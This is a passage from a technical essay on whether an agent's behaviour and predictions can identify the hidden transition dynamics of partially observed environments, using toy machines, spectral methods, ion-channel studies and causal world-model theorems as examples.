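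The paper's second theorem gives a condition under which a memory contains a model of the local dynamics. If someone can read the values of a rich enough set of probe goals from the memory, where each goal tests a prediction about the next state, then a decoder can recover the probabilities of the next state from the same memory. In ForkWorld, a decoder trained on the memory of the states-only recurrent network mispredicted 17% of the moves at the fork, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common outcome. For the agent without memory, the decoder did no better than guessing.

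The two domains in ForkWorld differ in something the agent can find out by trying. If the domains were Machine 1 and Machine 2, no goal about the display would call for different actions, so the first theorem would not require the memory to separate them. The second theorem would still give a decoder, but because the agent does not observe the hidden state, the state would have to be the display together with the job's age. The decoder would return, for each age, the chance that a job stays busy, which is the x in the table of predictive states.

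*Math for AI safety* (2026) discusses a related theorem that recovers a causal model from an agent's choices. It notes that such a result shows what the agent's competent answers imply about the environment, but not how, or even whether, the agent represents that model internally. Nayebi's theorem on memory goes further by ruling out any memory that merges histories the agent must distinguish, but it doesn't determine the form in which the agent stores the difference.

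### Asking again from the same point

To find where the agent switches, an observer must ask many questions about the same test after the same history. An observer who has a copy of the policy can feed it the history again. If the agent is a robot in a real building, the observer has to make the same history happen again, and for that needs the resets that Goyal and Yadav assume.

A particular record of sixty displays on one of the two machines would practically never recur, so waiting for an exact repetition is usually hopeless. But the predictions depend only on how long the current job has been busy, so a job that has been busy equally long will do. About 18% of new jobs stay busy for five further steps, so an observer who wants to ask about such a job needs five or six attempts on average. For older jobs the observer can accept near matches, because x lies between 0.797 and 0.800 for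 every job that has stayed busy for at least ten further steps. Goyal and Yadav's exponential saving comes from accepting such matches.

The conference page for their ICML 2026 paper has only an abstract, which doesn't include a proof, a formula for the error or a definition of the "sufficiently rich" class of goals. The abstract also covers only optimal agents, so it doesn't describe how quickly the recovered model worsens as regret rises.

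### Where the guarantees run out

The theorems about bets assume that the agent takes bets. A machine operator or a trained robot pursues other goals and may never have faced a choice between a test and a lottery. If it chooses at random, its regret on the bets is high, and the theorems imply nothing about it, even if it does its usual work well. The choices it makes in that work carry less information. In the earlier choice between waiting and resetting with ten steps left, the age at which the agent gives up on a job shows roughly where the chance of success from waiting drops below 0.914. This gives an inequality about one prediction, and the agent's normal work may supply only a few such inequalities.

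The observer also has to know the agent's goal. *Math for AI safety* points out that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour, because many combinations of goal and model fit the same choices. Specifying the goal in a bet avoids this problem, but only if the agent adopts that goal.

The guarantee doesn't cover distinctions that no goal tests, as Nayebi acknowledges. If every goal on the two machines were about what "reset" does, an agent with absurd beliefs about how long jobs last could still have no regret. The guarantee gradually weakens as a kind of question becomes rarer. Suppose the average regret is 0.001 and we look at pairs of histories that call for opposite bets with margins of at least 0.1. If all the questions are of one kind, the agent's memory can merge such a pair in at most 0.6% of cases. If that kind makes up only 1% of the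 questions, its limit rises to 60%.

An agent's own behaviour can also make some distinctions irrelevant to its predictions. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, describe an environment with one hidden bit and a noisy reading of it. One action draws a new value for the bit, and the other keeps the current value. An agent can keep the value indefinitely and gather ever more readings, so the environment has infinitely many predictive states. But a simple controller that never keeps the value for more than two steps in a row encounters only a few of these states. It can predict everything that will happen to it with a small, finite model, which doesn't cover what would happen if it kept the value for a third step.

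## The view that added structure restores identification

Knowing every prediction about the two machines still leaves a range of possible transition kernels. Yet statisticians often recover hidden dynamics from observations alone, and their theorems show that the two machines are exceptional in a precise sense. Under extra conditions on the environment, the probabilities of short observation sequences determine the entire kernel. The weakest of these conditions help little, though, and the strongest come close to specifying part of the kernel in advance.

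### The fewest states, and their names

Minimality requires that the environment has no more hidden states than are needed to produce its observable behaviour. Splitting B2 into two identical copies would give a four-state machine with the same behaviour, so minimality rules that machine out. But it doesn't rule out either of the two three-state machines, because the table of pasts and futures has rank three, and so no POMDP with two hidden states could reproduce their behaviour.

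Observations can only partly establish whether a model is minimal. The rank of that table is a lower bound on the number of hidden states, so a model with that many states is minimal. But the smallest POMDP may need more states than the rank, and no observation can show that the real environment has no redundant copies of states.

Conditions on the dynamics alone cannot determine how the hidden states are labelled. A set of r hidden states can be labelled in r! ways, all of which give the same observations. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, therefore count recovery up to relabelling as identification. The labels matter when someone outside the environment attaches a meaning to them, for instance by rewarding an agent for reaching "the slow state". Zhang and colleagues point out that a rough signature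 is then enough to match labels to states. For example, an engineer who knows only that slow jobs tend to last longer could tell which of Machine 1's two busy states is the slow one.

### Three readings of a battery light

The main positive result requires that different hidden states have different observation distributions, and that the transition matrix be invertible, so that different distributions over the current state lead to different distributions over the next. Three consecutive observations can then be enough to identify the hidden dynamics.

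Consider again the battery with the unreliable light, and an observer who knows that it has two hidden states but none of the probabilities. The observer has a large batch of batteries, reads each light, uses the battery once, reads the light again, uses the battery once more and takes a last reading. If half the batch starts out charged, the readings have these probabilities:

| First reading, last reading | Any middle reading | Middle reading green |
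|---|---|---|
| Green, green | 0.3270 | 0.2331 |
| Green, red | 0.2230 | 0.1119 |
| Red, green | 0.1755 | 0.0864 |
| Red, red | 0.2745 | 0.0936 |

Given the hidden state at the time of the middle reading, the three readings are independent. Let A be the matrix of joint probabilities of the first reading and the middle state, with a row for each reading and a column for each state. Let C hold the probabilities of the last reading given the middle state, with a row for each state. Let D be the diagonal matrix with the chance of a green light in each state. If N is the two-by-two matrix formed from the first column of numbers in the table and N(green) the one formed from the second, then

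N = A C and N(green) = A D C.

The observer knows only the left-hand sides. But if A and C are invertible, C cancels from the product

N(green) N⁻¹ = A D C C⁻¹ A⁻¹ = A D A⁻¹.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a column that the matrix merely rescales, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. The eigenvalues of A D A⁻¹ are the entries of D, and its eigenvectors are the columns of A. For the battery, the product has the rows (0.876, −0.304) and (0.144, 0.224). Its eigenvalues solve

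z² − 1.1z + 0.24 = 0,

which gives 0.8 and 0.3, the chances of a green light when the battery is charged and when it is flat.

The eigenvectors are proportional to (4, 1) and (19, 36). The first reading is green with probability 0.55 and red with probability 0.45, so the two scaled columns must add up to (0.55, 0.45). They are therefore (0.36, 0.09) and (0.19, 0.36). The entries of the first column sum to 0.45, the chance that the battery is charged at the middle reading.

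An observer who knows A can solve N = A C for C. The last reading is green with probability 0.75 if the battery was charged at the middle reading, and 0.30 if it was flat. If a charged battery stays charged with probability t, then 0.8t + 0.3(1 − t) = 0.75, so t = 0.9. The corresponding equation for a flat battery gives a zero probability of becoming charged, so the observer has recovered the whole kernel without seeing any battery's state.

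The calculation needs accurate inputs. If the observer uses 0.2331 instead of 0.2431, the larger eigenvalue comes out as 0.85, so an error of 0.01 in the probability becomes an error of 0.05 in the eigenvalue. An observer who infers these probabilities from an agent's lottery bets can do much worse, because even a little regret allows large errors in the predictions.

### Where the two conditions fail

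The printers that receive a new cartridge before every page violate the condition on transitions. Good and bad cartridges have different chances of a clean page, so the observation distributions are distinct. But the next cartridge doesn't depend on the present one, so the transition matrix has two identical rows. All four entries of N are then 0.25, so N has no inverse and the method stops at the first step. This is why the 20/80 and 10/90 versions are indistinguishable.

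A transition matrix can also be invertible but nearly useless in practice. Suppose the cartridge in the 20/80 printer flips between good and bad with probability 0.45 after each page. The chance that the first and third pages are both clean is then 0.2509, compared with 0.25 if the pages were independent. An observer would need about 230,000 groups of three pages to reduce the typical sampling error to the size of that difference.

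The two machines violate the other condition. "Wait" has an invertible transition matrix in both, but B1 and B2 always show "busy". Because there are three hidden states and only two displays, the observer has to use longer histories and tests in place of the first and last readings. Take three histories: the agent has just pressed "reset"; it has pressed "reset" and then "wait"; or it has pressed "reset" and "wait", seen "busy", and pressed "wait" again. In each case, the latest display is still covered. The chances of the two busy states are:

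| History | Machine 1: B1 | Machine 1: B2 | Machine 2: B1 | Machine 2: B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reset, wait | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Reset, wait (busy), wait | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

The matrix A D A⁻¹ for the display "busy" is the same for both machines. Its rows are (0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (−0.35, 0, 1), and its eigenvalues are 0, 1 and 1. The eigenvalue 0 belongs to idle, which never shows "busy", and the repeated eigenvalue 1 belongs to B1 and B2. Multiplying this matrix by any column that starts with a zero leaves the column unchanged. All four columns in the table are therefore eigenvectors, as is every mixture of them, so the calculation gives no reason to prefer Machine 1's pair to Machine 2's.

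An observer who assumes that there are only three hidden states can tell from the repeated eigenvalue that two of them look alike, and so that the theorem doesn't apply. If the number of states has no limit, this check fails too, because any eigenvalue could correspond to additional look-alike states.

### From Petrie to spectral learning

Statisticians first proved such results for hidden Markov models, which are POMDPs with only one action. According to Allman and colleagues, Petrie showed in 1969 that almost all hidden Markov models are identifiable up to relabelling, and he described explicitly where identification could fail. His conditions include an invertible transition matrix and a non-zero probability for every observation in every state. Both machines violate the second condition because "idle" never appears while a job is running.

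Allman and colleagues derive Petrie's result from a theorem by Joseph Kruskal about three-way tables. Kruskal's theorem uses a modified notion of rank: the largest number I such that every set of I rows of a matrix is linearly independent. Suppose that three variables are independent given a hidden class with r possible values, and write I₁, I₂ and I₃ for the Kruskal ranks of their probability tables, with one row per class. The joint distribution then determines everything up to relabelling if

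I₁ + I₂ + I₃ ≥ 2r + 2.

For the battery, each table has two distinct rows, so the ranks add up to exactly the required 6. For the two machines, the tables for past and future have rank 3, but the rows for B1 and B2 in the display's table are equal, so its Kruskal rank is only 1. The sum is 7, one short of the required 8. Making the display differ even slightly between B1 and B2 would raise the sum to 8. *Parameter identifiability of discrete Bayesian networks with hidden variables* (2014) states separately that when two of the tables have full rank, a Kruskal rank of 2 in the third is enough, and eigenvalue calculations like the one above recover the parameters.

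To apply the theorem to a long sequence, Allman and colleagues pick the hidden state in the middle and group the observations into those before it, the one it produces and those after it. They prove that for nearly all hidden Markov models with r states and κ possible observations, 2k + 1 consecutive observations suffice if

C(k + κ − 1, κ − 1) ≥ r,

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. Ten hidden states require 19 consecutive observations if there are two possible observations, 7 if there are three, and 5 if there are four. *Hidden Markov Model Identifiability via Tensors* (2013) uses Kruskal ranks to give conditions for models with one observer or several.

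Having at least as many equations as unknowns doesn't prove that a model is identifiable. Allman and colleagues cite an example by Leo Goodman with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no variables. The model has 14 free parameters and the observable probabilities have 15 degrees of freedom, but the distributions the model can produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many parameter values fit the same data.

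"Nearly all" means that the exceptions have measure zero, so someone who picked the probabilities at random would practically never hit one. Allman and colleagues argue that this is generally good enough for data analysis. It is much less reassuring for a machine that someone designed. The display shows "busy" in both B1 and B2 because nobody connected it to anything that tells them apart, and a random choice of probabilities would almost never produce that. Allman and colleagues face a milder version of this problem. If a statistician fixes the class proportions in advance, the remaining models form a thin slice of all the models. That slice might consist entirely of exceptions, so they need a further argument to show that it doesn't.

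In 2016, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues extended the eigenvalue method to POMDPs, using data from an acting agent. Methods that rely on eigenvalues and related decompositions are called spectral. The standard versions require at least as many possible observations as hidden states, which excludes the two machines.

### What the 2026 papers add

Zhang and colleagues ask how accurately the kernel can be recovered from finite data. They consider any candidate model that explains a recorded trajectory almost as well as the true one. If the observation matrix and every action's transition matrix have full rank, the candidate's kernels match the true ones, up to relabelling, with an error that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the trajectory's length. The same relabelling works for all actions, because they share one observation matrix and its columns can be matched in only one way.

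Their guarantee also requires the agent to take each action with at least some minimum probability after every observation, and to keep visiting every hidden state. A perfect agent pursuing its own goals doesn't do this, since it has no reason to press a button that makes success less likely. Someone watching it pursue those goals may therefore fail to learn a kernel that random button-pressing would have revealed.

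For environments with more hidden states than observations, Zhang and colleagues replace the condition on single observations with a condition on several steps, which requires that some sequence of actions give different distributions over the next few observations for different distributions over hidden states. They still require each state to have its own observation distribution, and they prove that no general guarantee is possible without this requirement.

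The proof starts from any POMDP in which all transitions have positive probability and two states produce each observation with the same probability. It uses an invertible matrix G that moves a little probability between these two states while preserving totals and the starting distribution. Replacing every transition matrix T with G⁻¹TG gives a second POMDP. Since the two states produce the same observations equally often, mixing them before an observation has the same effect as mixing them after it. The factors of G and G⁻¹ therefore cancel in the product that gives the probability of a sequence. If G mixes only a little, no probability becomes negative, so the new model is valid.

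The two states may still have very different futures, as do the quick and slow jobs in Machine 1, which the agent only ever encounters mixed together. The result shows that identification cannot be guaranteed for every POMDP with look-alike states, but some may still be identifiable, particularly if certain transitions are known to be impossible.

Recovery can be impractical even when the observation distributions are distinct. Zhang and colleagues construct environments that meet all these conditions but require a number of observations that grows exponentially with the number of hidden states. In these environments, past observations hardly distinguish certain mixtures of states. Their final theorem therefore also requires histories to separate all such mixtures reasonably well.

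*Toward Learning POMDPs Beyond Full-Rank Actions and State Observability* recovers the kernel only up to groups of look-alike states, which can't be separated. Its method starts from the update matrices of a predictive model, which contain the transition and observation matrices in an unknown coordinate system. Summing an action's update matrices over all observations gives its transition matrix in the same coordinates. The singular values of that matrix, which don't depend on the hidden states' names, show whether it has full rank. The full-rank condition can therefore be checked from data, assuming the number of hidden states equals the rank of the table of pasts and futures.

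For each action that passes this check, the method cancels the transition matrix, leaving a matrix whose eigenvalues are observation probabilities, as in the battery example. Two states may look alike under one action and different under another, so the method adds these matrices with random weights. The eigenvalues of the sum coincide only for states that look alike under every full-rank action. In Tiger, a standard test problem, an agent listens at two doors to learn which one hides a tiger. Listening doesn't move the tiger and gives different sounds for its two positions, so the method recovers the full model.

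When a group contains several states, the numbers the method assigns to them after any history add up to the correct probability of being somewhere in the group, but the individual numbers can't be read as probabilities of particular states. On the two machines, the groups are {idle} and {B1, B2}. The recovered model therefore gives the chance that the display will show "busy", which the observer could already get from predictions alone, but no information about the two types of job.

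The paper's experiments compare this method with expectation-maximisation, a standard algorithm that adjusts a model step by step to make the data more likely. Expectation-maximisation consistently learned models that predicted observations correctly but had the wrong matrices. When the kernel is identifiable, as in Tiger, wrong matrices must produce some wrong predictions, so the predictions were presumably very close but not exact. Small prediction errors can evidently accompany large errors in the kernel, even where the theorems guarantee that exact predictions would determine it.

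### Learning to act takes less

An agent can learn to act well under conditions that are too weak to identify the kernel. In 2022, Liu and colleagues introduced the weakly revealing condition to describe when reinforcement learning in POMDPs is "not scary". It requires different distributions over hidden states to produce observation distributions that differ by at least a set margin, measured by the smallest singular value of the observation matrix. Zhang and colleagues also use this condition, but they say the earlier guarantees mainly concern how far a learned policy falls short of the best one in episodic tasks.

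The printers that get a new cartridge for every page satisfy the condition, because good and bad cartridges have clearly different chances of a clean page. The observer still can't determine those chances, since the transition matrix isn't invertible. The two machines fail the condition for a single display but satisfy its two-step version, even though they are observationally equivalent. In each machine, any two different distributions over idle, B1 and B2 give different probabilities for the present display and the one after the next wait.

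With enough experience, an agent could therefore perform almost as well as possible on either machine without learning which one it was operating. Its low regret would then not be evidence that the conditions for recovering the kernel hold.

### Adding a sensor

Suppose the machine had a third button, "inspect", which leaves the state unchanged and lights a lamp with probability 0.9 in B1 and 0.1 in B2. For a newly started job, the lamp lights with probability 0.5 in Machine 1 and 0.9 in Machine 2. It lights on two inspections in a row with probability 0.41 in Machine 1 and 0.81 in Machine 2. A perfect agent asked to bet at even odds on whether the lamp will light both times would bet that it won't on Machine 1 and that it will on Machine 2.

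The observer doesn't need to know the lamp's accuracy in advance. "Inspect" never changes the state, so its transition matrix is the identity, which has full rank. It also gives B1 and B2 different observation distributions, so the eigenvalue method can recover the lamp's accuracy along with the rest of the kernel. The method still works if the lamp is inaccurate, but it needs more data. If the lamp lit with probability 0.51 in B1 and 0.49 in B2, an observer who inspected each new job once would have to distinguish a probability of 0.50 from 0.51, and it would take 2,500 jobs to bring the typical sampling error down to that difference.

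The sensor has to distinguish the states in question. The "sense" action in the earlier three-state example detects only the left end, so it doesn't help tell the other two states apart. Feedback on hidden-state goals can serve the same purpose as the lamp if it depends on whether a job is in B1 or B2. If the lamp responds to something hidden, its readings on the same job will tend to agree more often than independent readings would, and the observer can check for this. But no lamp can show that B1 is a single state, because two kinds of quick job might light it equally often.

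### Observations that determine the state

The strongest kind of sensor reveals the state completely, because each observation can come from only one hidden state. An observer who knows which observations belong to which state is back in the fully observed case, and the counting method works even when the transition matrix isn't invertible. An example is a robot whose camera never produces the same picture in two different rooms, although the observer still has to sort thousands of pictures by room.

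A weaker condition, decodability, lets the agent infer the state from its recent history as well as its latest observation. But the same history can determine the state under one machine's kernel and not under the other's. When the display has just turned busy, Machine 2 is certainly in B1, while Machine 1 is equally likely to be in B1 or B2. Observations therefore can't show how much a history reveals about the state.

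Decodability, the requirement that every history determine the state, rules out both machines, but another model with the same behaviour satisfies it. Its busy states are the possible ages of the job, each with its own chance of continuing, so it needs infinitely many of them. An observer who values having few states would instead choose one of the two machines.

### Impossible transitions

Sometimes an expert knows that certain transitions can't happen. The display leaves two of the five free numbers in the machines' hidden dynamics open, so two zeros in the right places can be enough. Each row of the following table starts from a different pair of zeros and gives the only kernel, up to relabelling, that fits the display:

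| What the expert knows | B1 stays | B1 to B2 | B1 ends | B2 stays | B2 to B1 | B2 ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs never change type | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Jobs all start in B1 and never return to it from B2 | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Jobs all start in B1 and can end only from there | 0.586 | 0.064 | 0.35 | 0.714 | 0.286 | 0 |

The first row is Machine 1, with new jobs split evenly between B1 and B2. If jobs never change type, the two rates that behaviour fixes, 0.5 and 0.8, must be the two types' chances of staying busy, and their equal weights must be the shares of new jobs. Only the names of the types are then left to choose. The second row is Machine 2. The third is a different machine, in which jobs in B2 have to pass back through B1 before they can finish.

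Since all three kernels fit equally well, the display can't confirm any of the three assumptions, but it can rule out others. For example, if all jobs started in B1 and could end only from B2, every new job would survive its first further wait, but 35% end there. Observations can thus count against the assumption that a probability is zero only if no equivalent machine has that zero.

Zhang and colleagues show that their error bound still holds when the observer considers only models with a known structure, provided the true model is among them. Their example is the heating of a building, where sensors measure the temperature of the air but not of the walls. By the laws of heat flow, all the transition probabilities depend on a few physical quantities, such as thermal resistance. But the bound holds only with full-rank matrices and the other conditions, so we can't conclude from it that such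 structure is enough to identify a kernel when those conditions fail.

### How biophysicists met the same problem

Researchers who study ion channels have dealt with machines of this kind since the 1980s. An ion channel is a protein pore in a cell membrane that opens and closes at random. A recording of the current through a single channel shows whether it is open, but not which of several closed states it is in. If a channel has one open and two closed states, the open state may lie between the two closed ones, so the channel must open to pass from one to the other. Or the closed states may lie in a row, so the channel reaches the second only through the first. If we label the open state "idle" and the closed states "busy", these two arrangements are the first and third rows of the table, and a steady recording can't distinguish them.

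Fredkin, Rice and colleagues found that such a recording determines at most 2 × (number of open states) × (number of closed states) quantities. With one open and two closed states, the limit is four, but a scheme in which every state can lead to every other has six rates. Kienker showed in 1989 that equivalent gating schemes are related by an invertible linear map, like the one between the two machines.

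Changing the experiment helped more than recording for longer. Many channels open when they bind a particular chemical, and the rate of binding should be proportional to its concentration while the other rates stay the same. Recordings at several concentrations can then rule out schemes that fit each recording separately but would need several rates to change together. Researchers can also apply the chemical suddenly, so the channels start from a known resting state instead of their usual mixture of states.

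The engineer could try something similar. Suppose cooling the machine is known to affect only slow jobs, and that it reduces B2's chance of staying busy from 0.8 to 0.7. In Machine 1, the chance that a new job survives its first further wait then drops from 0.65 to 0.60, because half of all jobs start in B2. In Machine 2 it stays at 0.65, because every job starts in B1. An agent that does well on observation goals at both temperatures would have to make bets that reflect these probabilities, so the engineer could tell from its behaviour which machine it has.

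This conclusion depends on cooling affecting nothing else. Someone who preferred Machine 1 could explain a steady 0.65 by supposing that cooling also reduces the share of quick jobs from a half to a quarter. At a temperature that raised B2's chance of staying busy to 0.9, the share would have to be 62.5%. Each further temperature requires another exact coincidence, which makes the explanation less plausible but never impossible.

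### Priors choose without identifying

An observer with no sensor, no known zeros and no control over the temperature can still judge one machine more plausible than the other by using a prior, which gives each model a probability before any data arrive. Data then change the odds between models according to how well each model predicted them. Equivalent models predict equally well, so the data never change the odds between Machine 1 and Machine 2. A preference for simple models may not decide between them either, because pressing "wait" gives six moves a non-zero probability in both machines.

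Six, Panse and colleagues (2026), in *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, take the prior from a language model. The model reads a description of a task and a few recorded trajectories (10 in their experiments), then writes a POMDP as a computer program. Their system, Pinductor, scores each program by how well its beliefs about the hidden state account for the recorded observations, and the language model then revises the code. The system has no access to the true hidden states. At the end, it picks at random from the programs whose scores are close to the best.

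In small grid worlds, a block-stacking task and the game Minesweeper, Pinductor performed about as well as a similar method that had access to the hidden states during learning. The agents' beliefs also became more concentrated on the true state as they acted. The priors therefore suited these tasks, which involve doors, keys and mines, things a language model has probably been trained on a lot of text about. Performance fell when the researchers withheld information about what the environment represented.

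Pinductor would give the two machines the same score, apart from sampling noise, so its choice between them would depend on which program the language model happened to write. A description saying that "some jobs are large and others small" would probably lead it to Machine 1, and one that mentioned overheating would probably lead it to Machine 2. Either description could be correct, and an engineer might reasonably rely on it, but the evidence for the choice would then come from the description, not from anything the agent did or saw.

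## Whether hidden dynamics matter when predictions agree

There are two views on whether the difference between Machine 1 and Machine 2 matters if pressing their buttons cannot reveal it. One is that it doesn't, because the predictive state is enough for every observation goal. A transition kernel then adds nothing that an agent could use or an observer could check, and choosing one gives a false impression of knowledge. The other view is that the kernel matters once the sensors, goals or mechanism change, because two kernels that gave the same predictions before may then give different ones.

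The two machines produce the same display, but their results can differ when the goal changes. Suppose a job uses extra power whenever it is in B2, and the new goal includes the cost of that power. In Machine 1, half of all jobs begin in B2 and stay there for five steps on average, which makes 2.5 extra-power steps per job. In Machine 2, a job in B1 has a 0.5 chance of leaving at each wait, including a 0.15 chance of moving to B2. Only 30% of jobs therefore ever reach B2, which makes 1.5 extra-power steps per job.

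### Repairing B2

Now suppose the engineer can repair whatever makes B2 slow. After the repair, a job in B2 stays there with probability 0.5 and ends with probability 0.5, and nothing else changes.

Before the repair, the mean busy time is the same in both machines. A state in which a job stays with chance q at each wait lasts 1/(1 − q) steps on average, so a job in B2 takes 5 steps to finish. In Machine 1, a job in B1 takes 2 steps, and the mean is

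½ × 2 + ½ × 5 = 3.5.

In Machine 2, all jobs start in B1. If m is the mean busy time from there, one step passes for certain, after which the job is still in B1 with chance 0.5 or has moved to B2 with chance 0.15:

m = 1 + 0.5m + 0.15 × 5, which also gives m = 3.5.

The repair reduces the time in B2 from 5 steps to 2. The mean in Machine 1 becomes ½ × 2 + ½ × 2 = 2. In Machine 2, the equation becomes m = 1 + 0.5m + 0.15 × 2, which gives m = 2.6. The repair shortens each visit to B2 by three steps in both machines, but half of all jobs visit B2 in Machine 1 and only 30% do in Machine 2.

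The same calculation gives a mean job length of 1.4 + 1.2t after the repair for the machines between these two, where a new job begins in B1 with probability t. An observer could now calculate t from the average job length, though they could learn nothing about it from the original machine.

### Why the equivalence doesn't cover the repair

The machines are equivalent under every sequence of "wait" and "reset", and the repair is not such a sequence. It changes the matrices that describe what "wait" does. The proof of equivalence relied on a rule that converts Machine 1's probabilities (b₁, b₂) for the busy states into (2b₁, b₂ − b₁) for Machine 2. If the repaired Machine 1 stays busy after a wait, its probabilities become (0.5b₁, 0.5b₂), and the rule predicts 0.5b₂ − 0.5b₁ for B2 in Machine 2. The repaired Machine 2 actually has

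0.15 × 2b₁ + 0.5 × (b₂ − b₁) = 0.5b₂ − 0.2b₁,

so the rule fails at the first step.

Someone who cares only about predictions can reasonably reply that, if repairs are possible, we can add a third button marked "repair B2" and include it in the tests. The larger list of predictions then distinguishes the machines, and a predictive state for three buttons is again enough for every observation goal. On this view, the machines had only ever differed in predictions about buttons that nobody had yet installed.

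That is true, but it doesn't help the engineer who has to decide whether to install the button, because a list of predictions for two buttons has no entry for a third. With a kernel, the engineer could predict the result in advance, provided they also knew which of its entries the repair will change. But the kernels of Machine 1 and Machine 2 give different predictions, and behaviour under the old buttons can't show which machine the engineer has. Any single forecast of the mean busy time after the repair is wrong by at least 0.3 steps for one of them.

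### Agents that cope with changes to the environment

An agent that performs well after such changes must know more than one that performs well only before them. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a precise version of this claim in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. They describe the environment as a causal network, in which each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its direct causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside the network. Their theorem uses local interventions, which replace a variable's value with a function of that value alone. Examples include setting a switch to "on", shifting an object two metres to the left and reversing a yes-or-no answer. The observer may also mix interventions by choosing between them at random with given probabilities.

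The agent learns which intervention occurred and makes one decision that earns it some utility. If it chooses optimally after every mixture of local interventions, an observer can infer from its decisions the causal network for everything that affects the utility, including variables the agent never sees. If its expected utility falls slightly short of the best possible, the observer recovers an approximate network, which may omit weak causal links and whose errors grow in proportion to the shortfall.

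The proof relies on finding the mixture at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose the agent has to guess whether a hidden variable Y is 1, and we want to know the probability q that Y is 1 after someone sets another hidden variable X to 1. The observer announces that X will be set to 1 with probability λ, and that Y will be set to 0 otherwise, so the chance that Y is 1 is λq. If an optimal agent starts to guess "1" when λ reaches 0.625, then 0.625q must be one half, so q is 0.8. The method is the same as comparing a bet with a lottery, but q describes a hidden mechanism here because the observer has intervened on one.

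Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had the same treatment, which may have cured some diseases and caused side effects. A doctor who can judge these patients' risks correctly from the first day, without trying things out, must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

The theorem covers almost all networks, but the exceptions include those in which a variable never affects the best decision. It also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence the environment, so it doesn't apply to an agent pressing buttons on the two machines. Richens and Everitt expect that this assumption can be removed, since it mainly serves to simplify the proofs.

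They also point out that an agent can't learn a causal model that its training data don't determine, and therefore can't adapt to the changes in question. For example, an agent trained only on the original display and then told that B2 has been repaired will make the same forecasts on both machines. An agent with low regret after the repair would reveal which machine it was operating, but it would need to have learned this from something other than the display.

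### New goals require less than new environments

This result differs from the theorem about an agent that pursues many goals in one environment. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals.

Their argument uses a state with two variables, X and Y, at the same moment. Suppose each is 0 or 1 with equal probability and they agree 90% of the time. The transition kernel can be the same whether X causes Y or Y causes X, so an agent that plans with this kernel can achieve any goal as well as possible without knowing which variable causes the other. But if someone forces X to be 1, Y will be 1 with probability 0.9 if X is the cause and 0.5 if Y is. An agent that has to do well after that change must know which is the cause.

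In this example, the agent sees the full state. Even an observer who recovers the whole transition kernel from the agent's choices cannot predict the effects of some interventions, because the kernel covers only the effects of the agent's own actions, and forcing X to be 1 is not one of those actions.

### Opposite answers about what would have happened

Nayebi shows that even an observer who knows the exact effect of every action may be unable to answer counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion. These questions form the third level of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy, above questions about correlations and questions about the effects of interventions.

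Nayebi's example has one state, two actions (0 and 1) and a hidden fair coin U that lands 0 or 1. In the first model, the outcome is U after either action. In the second, the outcome is U after action 0 and the opposite of U after action 1. In both models, each action leads to each outcome with probability one half, so the transition kernels are identical.

Now suppose the agent took action 0 and the outcome was 1, so the coin must have been 1. In the first model, action 1 would also have led to 1, but in the second it would have led to 0.

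For example, the actions could be withholding a drug or giving it, and outcome 1 could be recovery. In the first model, the drug has no effect on anyone. In the second, it saves every patient who would otherwise have died and kills every patient who would otherwise have recovered. In both models, a trial finds a recovery rate of 50% with and without the drug, so no trial, however large, can show which model is correct.

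Counterfactual answers matter in practice because they determine how useful a new sensor would be, although nobody can verify them without one. Suppose a blood test could reveal U before treatment. The test would be useless in the first model, but in the second, doctors could use it to give the drug only to the patients it would save, and everyone would recover.

The exception is a deterministic environment, where the state and action fully determine the next state. The kernel is then the same as the function that produces the outcome, so it is enough to answer the counterfactual questions too.

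### Predicting orbits without the force law

So far we have considered perfect predictors and known alternatives. For a trained system, we can ask whether learning to predict accurately leads it to learn the underlying mechanism. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on planetary motion, where Kepler's ellipses predicted the orbits long before Newton's law explained them.

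They simulated 10 million solar systems and recorded the positions of the planets and the sun at regular intervals, producing about 20 billion tokens. They then trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect on solar systems it had not seen, with an R² above 0.9999 (a perfect predictor scores 1).

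Vafa and colleagues then trained the network a little further to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it 1% of the true forces as examples. This should have been easy if the network had already learned something like Newton's mechanics, but its predictions were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's force predictions. They repeated the search on five separate samples and got five different formulas, all nonsensical. Three didn't contain the distance from the sun. When they ran the search on the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, they got Newton's law every time.

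Part of this task may have been impossible. When the sun is much heavier than a planet, the planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. A light planet and a heavy one can therefore follow practically the same orbit under different forces, so a model could predict positions perfectly without encoding which force applies. This doesn't explain why the distance was missing, though, because the orbits do show how a planet's acceleration weakens further from the sun.

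A second experiment used the board game Othello, in which two different positions can allow the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues trained networks on records of games and then tested whether they could reconstruct the board. The reconstructed board was often wrong but still allowed exactly the same next moves as the real one. Two such boards are not observationally equivalent, because their legal moves can differ later in the game. The network had kept enough information to predict the next legal moves, which is less than a full predictive state.

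Training on games also helped transformers little with new tasks. Vafa and colleagues measured how often a network gives the same answer for two games that lead to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one that started from scratch scored 0.71.

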